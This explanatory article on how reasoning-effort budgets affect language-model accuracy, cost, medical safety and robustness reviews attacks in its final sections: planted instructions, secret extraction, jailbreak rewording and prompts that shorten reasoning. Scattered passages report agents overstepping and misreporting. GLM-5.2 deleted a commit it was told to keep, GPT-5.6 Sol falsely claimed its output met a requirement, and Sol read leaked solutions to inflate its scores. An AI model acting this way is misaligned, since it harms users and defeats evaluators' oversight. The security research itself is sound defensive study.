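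These models also differ in ability, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of brevity. A better test is to shorten one model's traces. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write shorter traces, cutting its average from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. They say it beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 54.4%, on a matched budget, but only the average lengths match. Qwen3-8B could use up to 8,192 tokens on a hard problem, and Gemini could use about 2,000.

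### When reasoning crowds out the answer

A system may finish its reasoning but have too few tokens left under the cap for the visible reply. Suppose the cap is 2,000 tokens and the system uses 1,900 of them to work out a toddler's paracetamol dose. The remaining 100 may be enough for the dose but not for the warning that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol. A parent who got a blank reply would know something had gone wrong, but may not realize that this one is incomplete.

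A system can avoid this by setting separate limits for the reasoning and the reply. In the method Nie and colleagues tested, the model reasons up to one limit, and a separate call then reads the trace, finished or not, and writes the answer. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this method scored higher than a similar system with a shared limit. The gain was 12.2 points at 2,048 reasoning tokens, where 91% of traces were unfinished, and 2.2 points at 4,096, where 55% were. The method needs access to the trace, so a customer whose provider hides the reasoning cannot build it and has to set a higher limit instead.

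### Stopping too soon

Errors under a soft limit are harder to notice, because generation ends normally and the reply looks complete. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on four benchmarks at several effort levels. On the 2026 AIME, GPT-5.6 Luna got 75.7% of attempts right at `low` and 96.7% at `xhigh`, the highest level they tested on it. Kimi K3 went from 65.7% at `low` to 90.7% at `max`. The models probably scored lower at low effort because they settled on an answer too early, not because they were cut off, since each call could use 128,000 tokens.

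Skywork AI's researchers deliberately produced a mild form of this failure by blocking their model from writing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to begin a second look at the problem. Responses became 18% shorter, and accuracy on MMMU fell from 76.0% to 74.1%.

A little reasoning can be worse than none. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on the AIME with reasoning off and 72.3% at `low`. Both scores are uncertain by about ten points either way, but the model also scored higher on GPQA with reasoning off (81.8%) than at `low` (78.8%). This may be because the model works through the problem in its visible reply when reasoning is off, whereas at `low` it reasons briefly and then just answers.

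An agent that stops too soon often submits work without checking it. Sun and colleagues used a language model to label the steps in agents' trajectories and counted those that planned, ran or confirmed a check. On TerminalBench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average rose from 6.6 such steps at the lowest level to 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The researchers conclude that additional checking need not change the result. However, these two groups exclude every task whose result did change, and those are the tasks where a benefit from checking would appear.

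An operator can distinguish the four failures in the logs:

| Failure | How the run ended | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cut off | At the token limit | No visible answer; almost all output tokens are reasoning |
| Answer crowded out | At the token limit | Long trace, then a reply that breaks off |
| Answer settled too early | Normally | Few reasoning tokens; higher effort gives a different answer |
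| Work left unchecked | Normally | No test or inspection after the agent's last change |

A monitor that counts only limit hits will miss the last two failures. To find them, the operator has to rerun a sample of questions at higher effort and compare the answers.

### How extra reasoning goes wrong

Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to abandon a correct answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. In one, someone has an apple and an orange, the irrelevant detail is a probability about the apple's variety, and the model must say how many fruits the person has. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but were misled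 when a question resembled a well-known problem.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When they reasoned for longer, they relied less on sensible predictors and more on features with only a spurious connection to the grades. Worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures in models from 2025, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does in ordinary use.

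When models solve elementary arithmetic problems, much of the extra text they write is repetition. Srivastava and colleagues read about 5,000 responses and found that most long traces consisted of repeated checks, self-contradiction, irrelevant exploration or, in fewer than 2% of cases, a failure to stop. In about 11%, the model used the extra tokens to break the problem into useful steps. When calculating one mean, Phi-4-reasoning wrote 2,891 tokens, lost track of the calculation while checking it and gave the wrong result.

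An agent can do damage while it checks its work. In one TerminalBench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort it ran more checks than at its lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was required to keep. The lower-effort run passed. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement when it did not. These examples show that a model's own checks may not test what the user needs, but each comes from a single run, so neither shows that higher effort usually causes the error.

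### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model's average score can rise at a higher effort setting even though the model fails some tasks it solved at a lower one. Sun and colleagues call these tasks the regression set. They looked for regression sets on the AIME (30 problems, ten attempts each), GPQA (198 questions, four attempts each), TerminalBench (89 tasks) and a 44-task sample of SWE-Bench Pro. On the last two, agents had only one attempt per task at each effort level.

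On GPQA, a model called Inkling solved 21 questions at `medium` that it had missed at `low`, and missed 5 that it had solved, for a net gain of 16. A question counted as solved if any of the four attempts was right. On TerminalBench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five between `high` and `xhigh`, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

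That fall looks like evidence of harm, but it could easily be chance. Only the 13 tasks whose result changed are informative. If the additional effort made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, as in 13 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to five is:

p = 2 × [C(13,0) + C(13,1) + … + C(13,5)] / 2¹³ = 2 × 2,380 / 8,192 ≈ 0.58

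where C(13,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 13. A result this uneven would occur 58% of the time even if effort had no effect. With 13 changes, the split would have to be eleven to two before p fell below 0.05.

The test does not show that `xhigh` is harmless either. The 95% interval for the change in Sol's solve rate runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5.

Regression sets appear even when effort has no effect. Suppose 26 tasks each have a 50% chance of success at both effort levels. With one run per task at each level, an average of 6.5 tasks would go from solved to failed and another 6.5 from failed to solved. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the losses as observed reversals, not established declines in the chance of success. They accepted single runs so that they could test eight models.

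To check their findings, they analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort, but again at rates comparable to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 lost twelve tasks and gained seven between `high` and `xhigh` (p ≈ 0.36 on the same paired test). Using four runs reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it, because a task with a constant 20% chance of success per run would still count as lost about 24% of the time.

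Some tasks lost at higher effort may also have failed because of a tight limit. TerminalBench stops each task after a fixed time, and higher effort generally takes longer. The SWE-Bench Pro results follow the benchmark's rule that a correct solution costing more than $5 counts as a failure. Testers should check whether a run hit a time or spending limit before blaming its failure on too much reasoning.

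Whatever the cause, an operator who raises the effort level cannot assume that the system will still pass every task it passed before. Retesting only the tasks it failed at the lower level would miss all the new failures.

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a series of images from inside a simulated apparatus and asks it to work out which hidden controls someone operated at each step. An answer counts only if every step is right. High effort raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

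On the benchmark's 200 six-step questions, the fall is from 31 correct answers to 16. Even if the two sets of correct answers did not overlap, giving 31 losses and 16 gains, the paired test would give p ≈ 0.04. Any overlap would make the evidence stronger. Additional reasoning might hurt on this task because each operation has effects that persist in later images, so a mistake about an early step can distort the interpretation of everything after it. The two models had opposite results, so an operator cannot assume that an effort setting tested on one model will suit another, even on the same task.

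Gains from higher effort can be misleading too. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, each task's code history could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at `low` and 75.0% at `xhigh`, and its solve rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1% at both levels. Other models still benefited from higher effort, including Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5% at `low` to 70.5% at `max`. A tester who sees accuracy rise with budget should therefore check whether the model is finding existing solutions more often.

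### Paying for effort that changes nothing

On many tasks, higher effort raises the cost without changing the result. Srivastava and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 97% on elementary arithmetic at low, medium and high effort, while its token use rose by about 8%.

For agents, the increase is much larger. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, including the cheapest. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. More typically, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on the original SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at `low` to $1.24 at `xhigh`. Its trajectories grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4, and rereading the longer history accounted for about 44% of the added cost. These ratios don't describe a whole workload, because they cover only tasks the model finds easy. But an operator usually can't tell in advance which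 tasks those are. Where a reliable check exists, the operator can avoid much of this cost by laddering, which means starting at the lowest level and moving up only after a failed check.

Switching reasoning off does not reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at `low`. Input charges were $0.0258 per task with reasoning off, compared with $0.0021 at `low`. This increase far outweighed the saving on reasoning tokens, so the total cost was 4.58 times as high.

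## Medical answers under different budgets

A larger budget makes medical answers safer only if it reduces dangerous errors. Average accuracy can rise without that happening.

Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions about drug doses. With 2,000 tokens per answer, it gets 800 right. Of the other 200, it needlessly refers 100 to a pharmacist, runs out of tokens on 70 and recommends a dangerous dose on 30. With 16,000 tokens, it gets 900 right, needlessly refers 60, runs out of tokens on 10 and recommends a dangerous dose on 30. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the rate of dangerous answers stays at 3%.

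This could happen if the 30 dangerous answers come from wrong facts the model learned in training, such as an outdated maximum dose. Longer reasoning improves the calculation but starts from the same wrong number. Patients could even be worse off if staff trust the more accurate system and check it less. If pharmacists used to catch 20 of the 30 dangerous answers and now catch 15, the number reaching patients rises from 10 to 15.

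### Voting on radiology questions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form to count dangerous errors separately from other errors. Before they ran any model, a radiologist on the team labelled all 865 answer options. An option is high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, unsafe, applies if the option directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. A third label marks options that contradict the radiologist's short explanation of the correct answer.

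One question describes a newborn with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel. The correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome. Two of the three wrong options are high-risk because they would lead to different treatment. The third is an overlapping condition, and choosing it would change little.

The researchers varied inference compute by changing the number of parallel attempts at each question. Eight models answered each question once with random variation switched off, then repeatedly with it on. For the repeated attempts, six models answered each question 20 times, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 5 times and DeepSeek-R1 answered 3 times, and the most common answer counted. Reasoning models could write up to 4,096 tokens per attempt in both conditions, so the test did not vary the length of reasoning.

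Each model did this under three conditions: with no supporting text, with articles retrieved from the radiology reference site Radiopaedia, and with the radiologist's explanation plus one distracting sentence.

| Supporting text | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, one answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved articles | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
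| Explanation with a distraction | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Without supporting text, voting gave each model an average of 1.4 more correct answers out of 200 and 0.6 fewer high-risk errors. The rate of unsafe answers stayed at 1.1%. Across all 24 combinations of model and supporting text, the average change was below half a point on every measure, with standard errors of similar size. These results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

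Voting corrects errors a model makes at random, but not errors it makes consistently. If a model picks the right option 60% of the time and one particular wrong option 40% of the time, a vote among 21 independent attempts is right about 83% of the time. If it picks that wrong option 90% of the time, the vote is almost always wrong. Most errors in this test seem to have been consistent, since without supporting text, the average single attempt in the voting condition was right 79.8% of the time and the vote was right 80.0%.

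Wind and colleagues also counted "dangerous overconfidence", meaning high-risk or unsafe errors on which nearly all of a model's attempts agreed. On a four-option question with 20 attempts, their threshold requires at least 19 identical answers. Without supporting text, the rate was 6.9%, compared with 9.1% for all high-risk errors, so the models were nearly unanimous on about three-quarters of their high-risk errors. An operator who pays for more computation or a human review only when attempts disagree would miss most of these errors.

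Using different models did not solve this. The researchers formed four groups of three models and took a majority vote in each. Without supporting text, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. On average across the tests, the groups were slightly less accurate than their best member and made more high-risk errors. Two groups had almost the same accuracy, 86.5% and 85.5%, but one made 9 high-risk errors and the other 15. That difference could be chance, but accuracy scores alone would not show it.

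### Evidence compared with computation

In the main experiment, 34 models answered without voting. Giving them the radiologist's explanation, without the distracting sentence, raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Half of the explanations had 32 words or fewer.

The eight models in the voting test were stronger than this average, so comparing the two effects within that group is fairer. There, the explanation with a distraction raised accuracy by 15.2 points and cut high-risk errors by 6.6 points. Both changes were roughly twenty times as large as those from voting.

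But a hospital cannot get evidence of this quality, because the radiologist wrote each explanation knowing the correct answer. Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. They also tested three methods that a hospital could use: retrieving once from Radiopaedia, running a multi-step search that produced a structured report, and filling the model's context window with retrieved passages. The last column of the table below is calculated from their averages.

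| Supporting text | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Single retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Full context window | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |

The multi-step search does more work than the single retrieval and is 2.1 points more accurate, so an operator who compared only accuracy would choose it, but it is worse on both measures of danger.

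Filling the context window increased the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds and raised accuracy by only half a point, but high-risk errors fell by 1.4 points. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, which counts a missing answer as wrong but never as dangerous. If a tight token limit cut off answers that would have been dangerous, this scoring would also show a lower high-risk rate and the same accuracy, even though the system had only stopped answering.

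The last column also weakens the claim in the paper's title. In every row, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, and about 43% of all the wrong options were labelled high-risk. The models' mistakes were therefore about as dangerous as wrong options picked at random. Higher accuracy mostly came with fewer high-risk errors in this test, and the exceptions occurred only where the differences in accuracy were small. An operator choosing between two neighbouring budgets is likely to face differences that small.

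The absolute rates depend heavily on who labelled the options. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first radiologist's labels, marked 69% of all options as high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If nearly all of the second radiologist's high-risk labels fell on wrong options, about 90% of the wrong options would be high-risk, and the high-risk rate would hardly differ from the plain error rate. The two radiologists barely agreed beyond chance on contradictions. A hospital using such labels should have several clinicians agree on how they are defined before testing any budgets.

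The researchers told the models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so the study could not test whether models with a larger budget would add a missing warning or a false reassurance. The models saw no images and could not ask for more information. On 62 of the 200 questions, no option was labeled high-risk, so the models could not make a high-risk error.

### Written replies on HealthBench

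HealthBench, the medical benchmark in AISI's study, tests written replies to health conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, with points for desirable content and deductions for undesirable content. A reply's score is its net points divided by the maximum it could earn. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 conversations from the benchmark's hard subset and graded the replies with GPT-4o-mini.

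All six models' scores plateaued within 16,000 tokens. Raising the cap from there to 10 million added an average of 0.3 points. The gain was 0.5 points when the harness showed models their score after each submission and 0.1 when it did not. But models rarely used the larger allowance, because in at least 99.5% of runs the harness stopped them for repeating essentially the same answer.

In the same runs, crediting a model's best submission instead of its first added 14.2 points, much more than the 0.3-point difference between token budgets. This is compatible with the plateau, partly because the extra submissions came early. Models made 90% of the gain within three submissions, and three short replies probably fit within 16,000 tokens. The budget comparison starts at 16,000 tokens, so it leaves out any earlier gains.

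The two numbers also use different scales. The 0.3 points are a change in the average score, while the 14.2 points are a change in the share of runs that pass a threshold of 0.38, the median of the runs' best scores. Improving a reply from 0.36 to 0.40 adds little to the average but turns a fail into a pass. The reported figures imply that about 35% of runs passed on the first submission and about 50% on the best one.

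A patient would not necessarily receive that best reply. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs, they found that models tended to abandon good answers on this benchmark. A service that asks a model to reconsider its advice and sends the final version could therefore use more compute and deliver a worse answer.

Grading errors may exaggerate both the gain from resubmission and the later decline. In a check against two stronger models, on replies where those two roughly agreed, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored 17% of replies more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out over many submissions, which is true of the average score but not of the highest. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of three submissions scored more than 0.2 too high would be 43%. The grader probably makes similar errors on similar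 replies, so the real effect is smaller. But picking the highest of several noisy scores still raises the apparent gain from resubmission, and it makes the final reply look worse than the "best" one even when the two are equally good.

Splitting the 10 million tokens across ten parallel attempts raised the share of conversations with at least one passing reply from 50.1% to 78.4%. However, a parent who gets ten different answers about a child's fever cannot tell which one passed.

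A HealthBench score also does not measure harm separately from usefulness. Suppose a larger budget leads a model to add two useful pieces of advice worth 5 points each and a harmful instruction that loses 8 points. The net score rises by 2. McFadyen and colleagues report net scores, so harmful statements could become more or less common while the curve stays flat. The models also had no tools, so the test cannot measure whether a larger budget would lead them to look up a dose.

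### Length of reasoning

Neither experiment varied how long a model reasons before giving a single answer, which is what an effort setting controls. All the HealthBench runs used high effort or above, so the plateau does not show that an operator could switch a medical assistant to `low` without losing accuracy.

Extra computation may still improve performance on other medical tasks. As evidence, McFadyen and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on medical reasoning and by Byun and colleagues (2026) on clinical reasoning. They suggest that the HealthBench curve may be flat because the models lack the necessary knowledge, the grader cannot recognise further improvement, or the harness is poorly suited to the task. A lack of knowledge would fit their finding that newer models scored hardly any better on HealthBench than older ones. If that is the cause, models would gain little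 from longer reasoning but might improve a lot with access to a reliable reference.

### Facts the model never asks for

In both evaluations, the model starts with all the information it will get, whereas a doctor has to decide which tests to order. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases, each in three rounds. In every round, a model could request clinical data one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

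Models obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when genetic results became important for choosing treatment. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the third. The reasoning traces generally grew longer over the same rounds, but longer reasoning cannot supply a test result that the model never requested.

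Models that obtained more of the data were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that forcing a model to make more requests would help, since a stronger model may be better at both requesting data and interpreting it. Braitsch and colleagues also did not compare budgets. Still, their results suggest that lowering a clinical agent's effort could be risky. Claude makes fewer tool calls at lower effort levels, according to Anthropic's documentation, and each request for a test result would be a tool call.

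Reading the traces may not reveal that a model missed essential data, because its reasoning can be sound and still omit the genetic test that would have changed the treatment. Among the 17 models that provided full traces, 91% of the traces scored above the threshold for good clinical reasoning on a rubric adapted from one used to assess clinicians. A tester comparing budgets for a clinical agent should therefore list the essential data for each case in advance and record whether the agent requested them. Clinicians would also need to label the dangerous treatment plans, because the scores in this test measure how correct a plan is, not how much harm it could do.

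## Refusals and resistance to planted instructions under different budgets

Extra computation cannot supply a medical fact that the model never learned, but it may help the model follow a security rule, because the rule and the attack are often both in the prompt. A model told to treat a web page only as data has the information it needs to ignore a command hidden there, provided it works out which text is from the page and which is its instructions.

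Researchers test three related behaviours separately. In a planted-instruction test, the model passes if it ignores a command hidden in a document. Reasoning could help it trace where the command came from and check it against the operator's rules. In a secret-keeping test, the prompt contains a password or confidential text that someone tries to extract. A model that reasons first might notice that answering an indirect question would reveal the secret. In a refusal test, the user asks for something harmful. By reasoning, the model could recognise a harmful purpose behind innocent wording, but it could also produce a justification for answering.

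Each test also needs a matching set of ordinary tasks, to catch a system that simply refuses everything.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

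In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Longer attacks worked more often, but at any given length, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. The success rate also fell with more reasoning when models answered questions from a web page containing planted instructions. In most settings, enough reasoning brought it to zero.

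The attack success rate did not always fall steadily as the computation budget grew. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the rate rose at first and fell only at larger budgets. Models with very little computation resisted the attack, apparently because they could not carry out the instruction. An operator who compared only a very small budget with a moderate one could wrongly conclude that reasoning makes the system less secure.

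Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The models' resistance rose almost steadily with computation. But another AI system that could reword each request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Once the rewording removes the harmful purpose, answering may no longer break OpenAI's policy, but the grader still judges the answer against the original request. That would make the failure partly a scoring problem, although the attacker may still get useful information.

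Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five compute levels, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
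| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The averages are imprecise because each comes from 20 successes. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 2.3 attempts at level 1 and 4.9 at level 5, and levels 2 to 4 would be indistinguishable. Doubling the attempts needed is also only a modest obstacle to someone who can automate them.

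The last row probably overstates the benefit of computation. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had succeeded against levels 2 to 5, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had succeeded against levels 1 to 4. If prompts that succeed against a higher level tend to be stronger, level 1 had the harder test.

At every compute level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on those with reasoning of median length, so longer reasoning on a particular question is not a sign of safety. A confusing attack may cause both the long reasoning and the failure. Some attackers provoke long reasoning deliberately.

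Attackers can also plant text that gets a model to reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A high effort setting is a soft limit, so it does not guarantee the amount of reasoning that protected the models in these tests. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning.

### Twelve open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran all three tests on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to set the length of the reasoning between 100 and 16,000 tokens. The table gives their examples of how the share of attacks resisted changed over that range, first when they scored the final answer and then when they scored the reasoning. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B come from Alibaba, and R1-Qwen-14B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output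 of its R1 model.

| Test | Cases | Final answer | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a planted instruction | 500 | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% to below 20% |
| Keeping a secret | 570 | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Refusing a harmful request | 450 | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Models generally: down by 20% to 40% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on planted instructions mainly to the model recognising and applying a rule in their prompt, which explicitly prohibited following any instructions in the data. An operator whose prompt contains no such rule has little reason to expect the same gain. The planted instructions were also harmless, unrelated questions, and QwQ-32B answered about a quarter of them even with 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

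The secret-keeping prompts also stated a rule, but the models received the harmful requests with no added instructions. Wu and colleagues suggest that refusals barely changed because harmful requests are ambiguous, as Zaremba and colleagues had argued. The lack of a stated rule would explain the result equally well. Repeating the refusal test with a written policy in the prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

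The secret-keeping score counts a failure only if the model discloses the exact secret phrase, so a reply that gave away most of a password would pass.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra computation adds the most protection to models that are already robust, and that it helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, an operator with a model that resists attacks poorly should first train it lightly on adversarial inputs, which would make additional reasoning more effective later.

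### When reasoning is visible or can trigger actions

The result reverses when the reasoning text is scored (last column of the table). The longer a model reasoned, the more often its reasoning text contained something the attacker wanted.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the final output, so there is no harm if the model considers the instruction in its trace and then rejects it. But if the model repeats a password in its trace while deciding not to reveal it, anyone who can read the trace can see the password. A trace can also contain dangerous details when the reply is a refusal.

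Large commercial providers commonly hide raw reasoning traces, but an operator running an open model decides whether users see them. Anyone who displays traces should run the secret-keeping and refusal tests on both the traces and the replies, at the budget they plan to use. Traces kept in logs need the same protection as the secrets in the prompt.

Hiding the reasoning is not a complete defence. Wu and colleagues cite a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

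If a model can call tools while it reasons, a planted instruction can also take effect before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could write tool calls inside their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every planted call when its budget was 100 tokens, but only about 87% of them when it was 8,000.

This is weak evidence about commercial agents, because the open models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning. A budget of 100 tokens also leaves little room to write any call, legitimate or not. A better test would count both the legitimate and the harmful calls completed at each budget.

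### How risk adds up over a trace

Wu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer visible reasoning should leak more. Let p be the smallest chance, at any point in the trace, that the next token is harmful, for instance because it reveals a secret. The chance that the first token is harmless is then at most 1 − p, the chance that the first two are both harmless is at most (1 − p)², and so on. For a trace of L tokens:

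chance of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

The formula assumes that the risk at each token stays at or above p whatever the model has already written, though the tokens need not be independent. This is a strong assumption, because once a model has decided not to mention a password, the risk at each later token may be close to zero. Suppose the risk per token starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every 100 tokens. The total risk then levels off at about 1.4% as the trace gets longer. Since p is the smallest risk at any token, it would be almost zero in a long trace, and so would the bound.

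Even without any assumption about p, continuing a trace cannot remove a harmful token already in it. This applies when the only change is where the reasoning stops. Raising the effort setting can change the reasoning from the first token, so a longer trace at high effort could still be safer than a shorter one at lower effort.

Measured results for repeated attacks can differ widely from such a formula. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The figures cover planted instructions in a system that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. It probably rose more slowly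 because some attacks succeed easily while others almost never work. The risk per token probably varies between prompts in the same way, so an operator should measure leaks at several budgets instead of extrapolating from one.

### When a model settles on refusing

Longer reasoning can improve refusals only if the decision to refuse or comply is still open during the reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* with four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them designed to get around refusals, and 2,885 harmless prompts likely to trigger unnecessary refusals.

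Researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would give 50%). The text of that token was far less predictive. Much of the outcome therefore depends on how the model processes the prompt before it writes any visible reasoning.

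The researchers then cut traces off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their natural length and generated eight replies from each. If q is the share of those replies that refuse, their measure of disagreement is:

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

The disagreement score is 0 when all eight replies agree and 1 when they split evenly; a seven-to-one split gives 0.44. After 20% of the reasoning, the average score was already below 0.2, so the remaining 80% rarely changed whether the model refused. The first 20% may still have affected that decision, and in a long trace it can be hundreds of tokens.

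Turning on reasoning left the usual response unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often. Varying the length of the reasoning gave a similar pattern, and forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed little.

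The results on harmless prompts show that the budget mostly changed how readily each model answers sensitive prompts, whether harmful or not. A tester who used only harmful prompts would conclude that a larger budget makes GPT-OSS-20B safer and the other three models more dangerous. Prompting the models to consider safety as they reasoned had a similar effect to changing the budget. One such method reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 32.5% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 44.9%.

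Readers of the traces can misjudge how much the reasoning contributes. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Ri and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the final reply for 71% to 92% of those switches. They compared 100 replies from before each switch with 100 from after it, so they could have missed small effects. Even so, a trace that appears to weigh a request carefully is poor evidence that the extra tokens improved the decision.

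### Harmful goals that a model has to infer

Effort made a much larger difference in a test where no single passage stated the harmful goal. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models harmful requests. On average, 95% of responses were safe when the request appeared explicitly in a context of 64,000 tokens, but about 42% were safe when the model had to infer the same goal from information scattered through the text.

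They then varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the inferred goals. The table gives the share of safe responses.

| Context | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrounding text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

An operator who moved from medium to low effort to save money would raise the share of unsafe responses from 9% to 28% in short contexts and from 60% to 88% in long ones. Moving from medium to high effort lowers the share by almost nothing in short contexts but by 23 points in long ones, so the right budget depends on the length of the input. Testing only explicit requests could miss these differences, because models usually refuse those requests anyway.

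The true rates of harmless responses may be lower than those reported. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the maximum score for fulfilling the harmful goal, so a partly harmful answer counted as safe.

Traces from the smaller GPT-oss-20b, with 16,000 tokens of context, suggest why higher effort helped. At low effort, the model failed to recognise the goal as harmful in 72.7% of cases. At high effort, this fell to 13.0%, while average reasoning length rose from 311 to 3,884 characters. Cases in which the model gave a warning but complied anyway fell from 20.3% to 10.0%.

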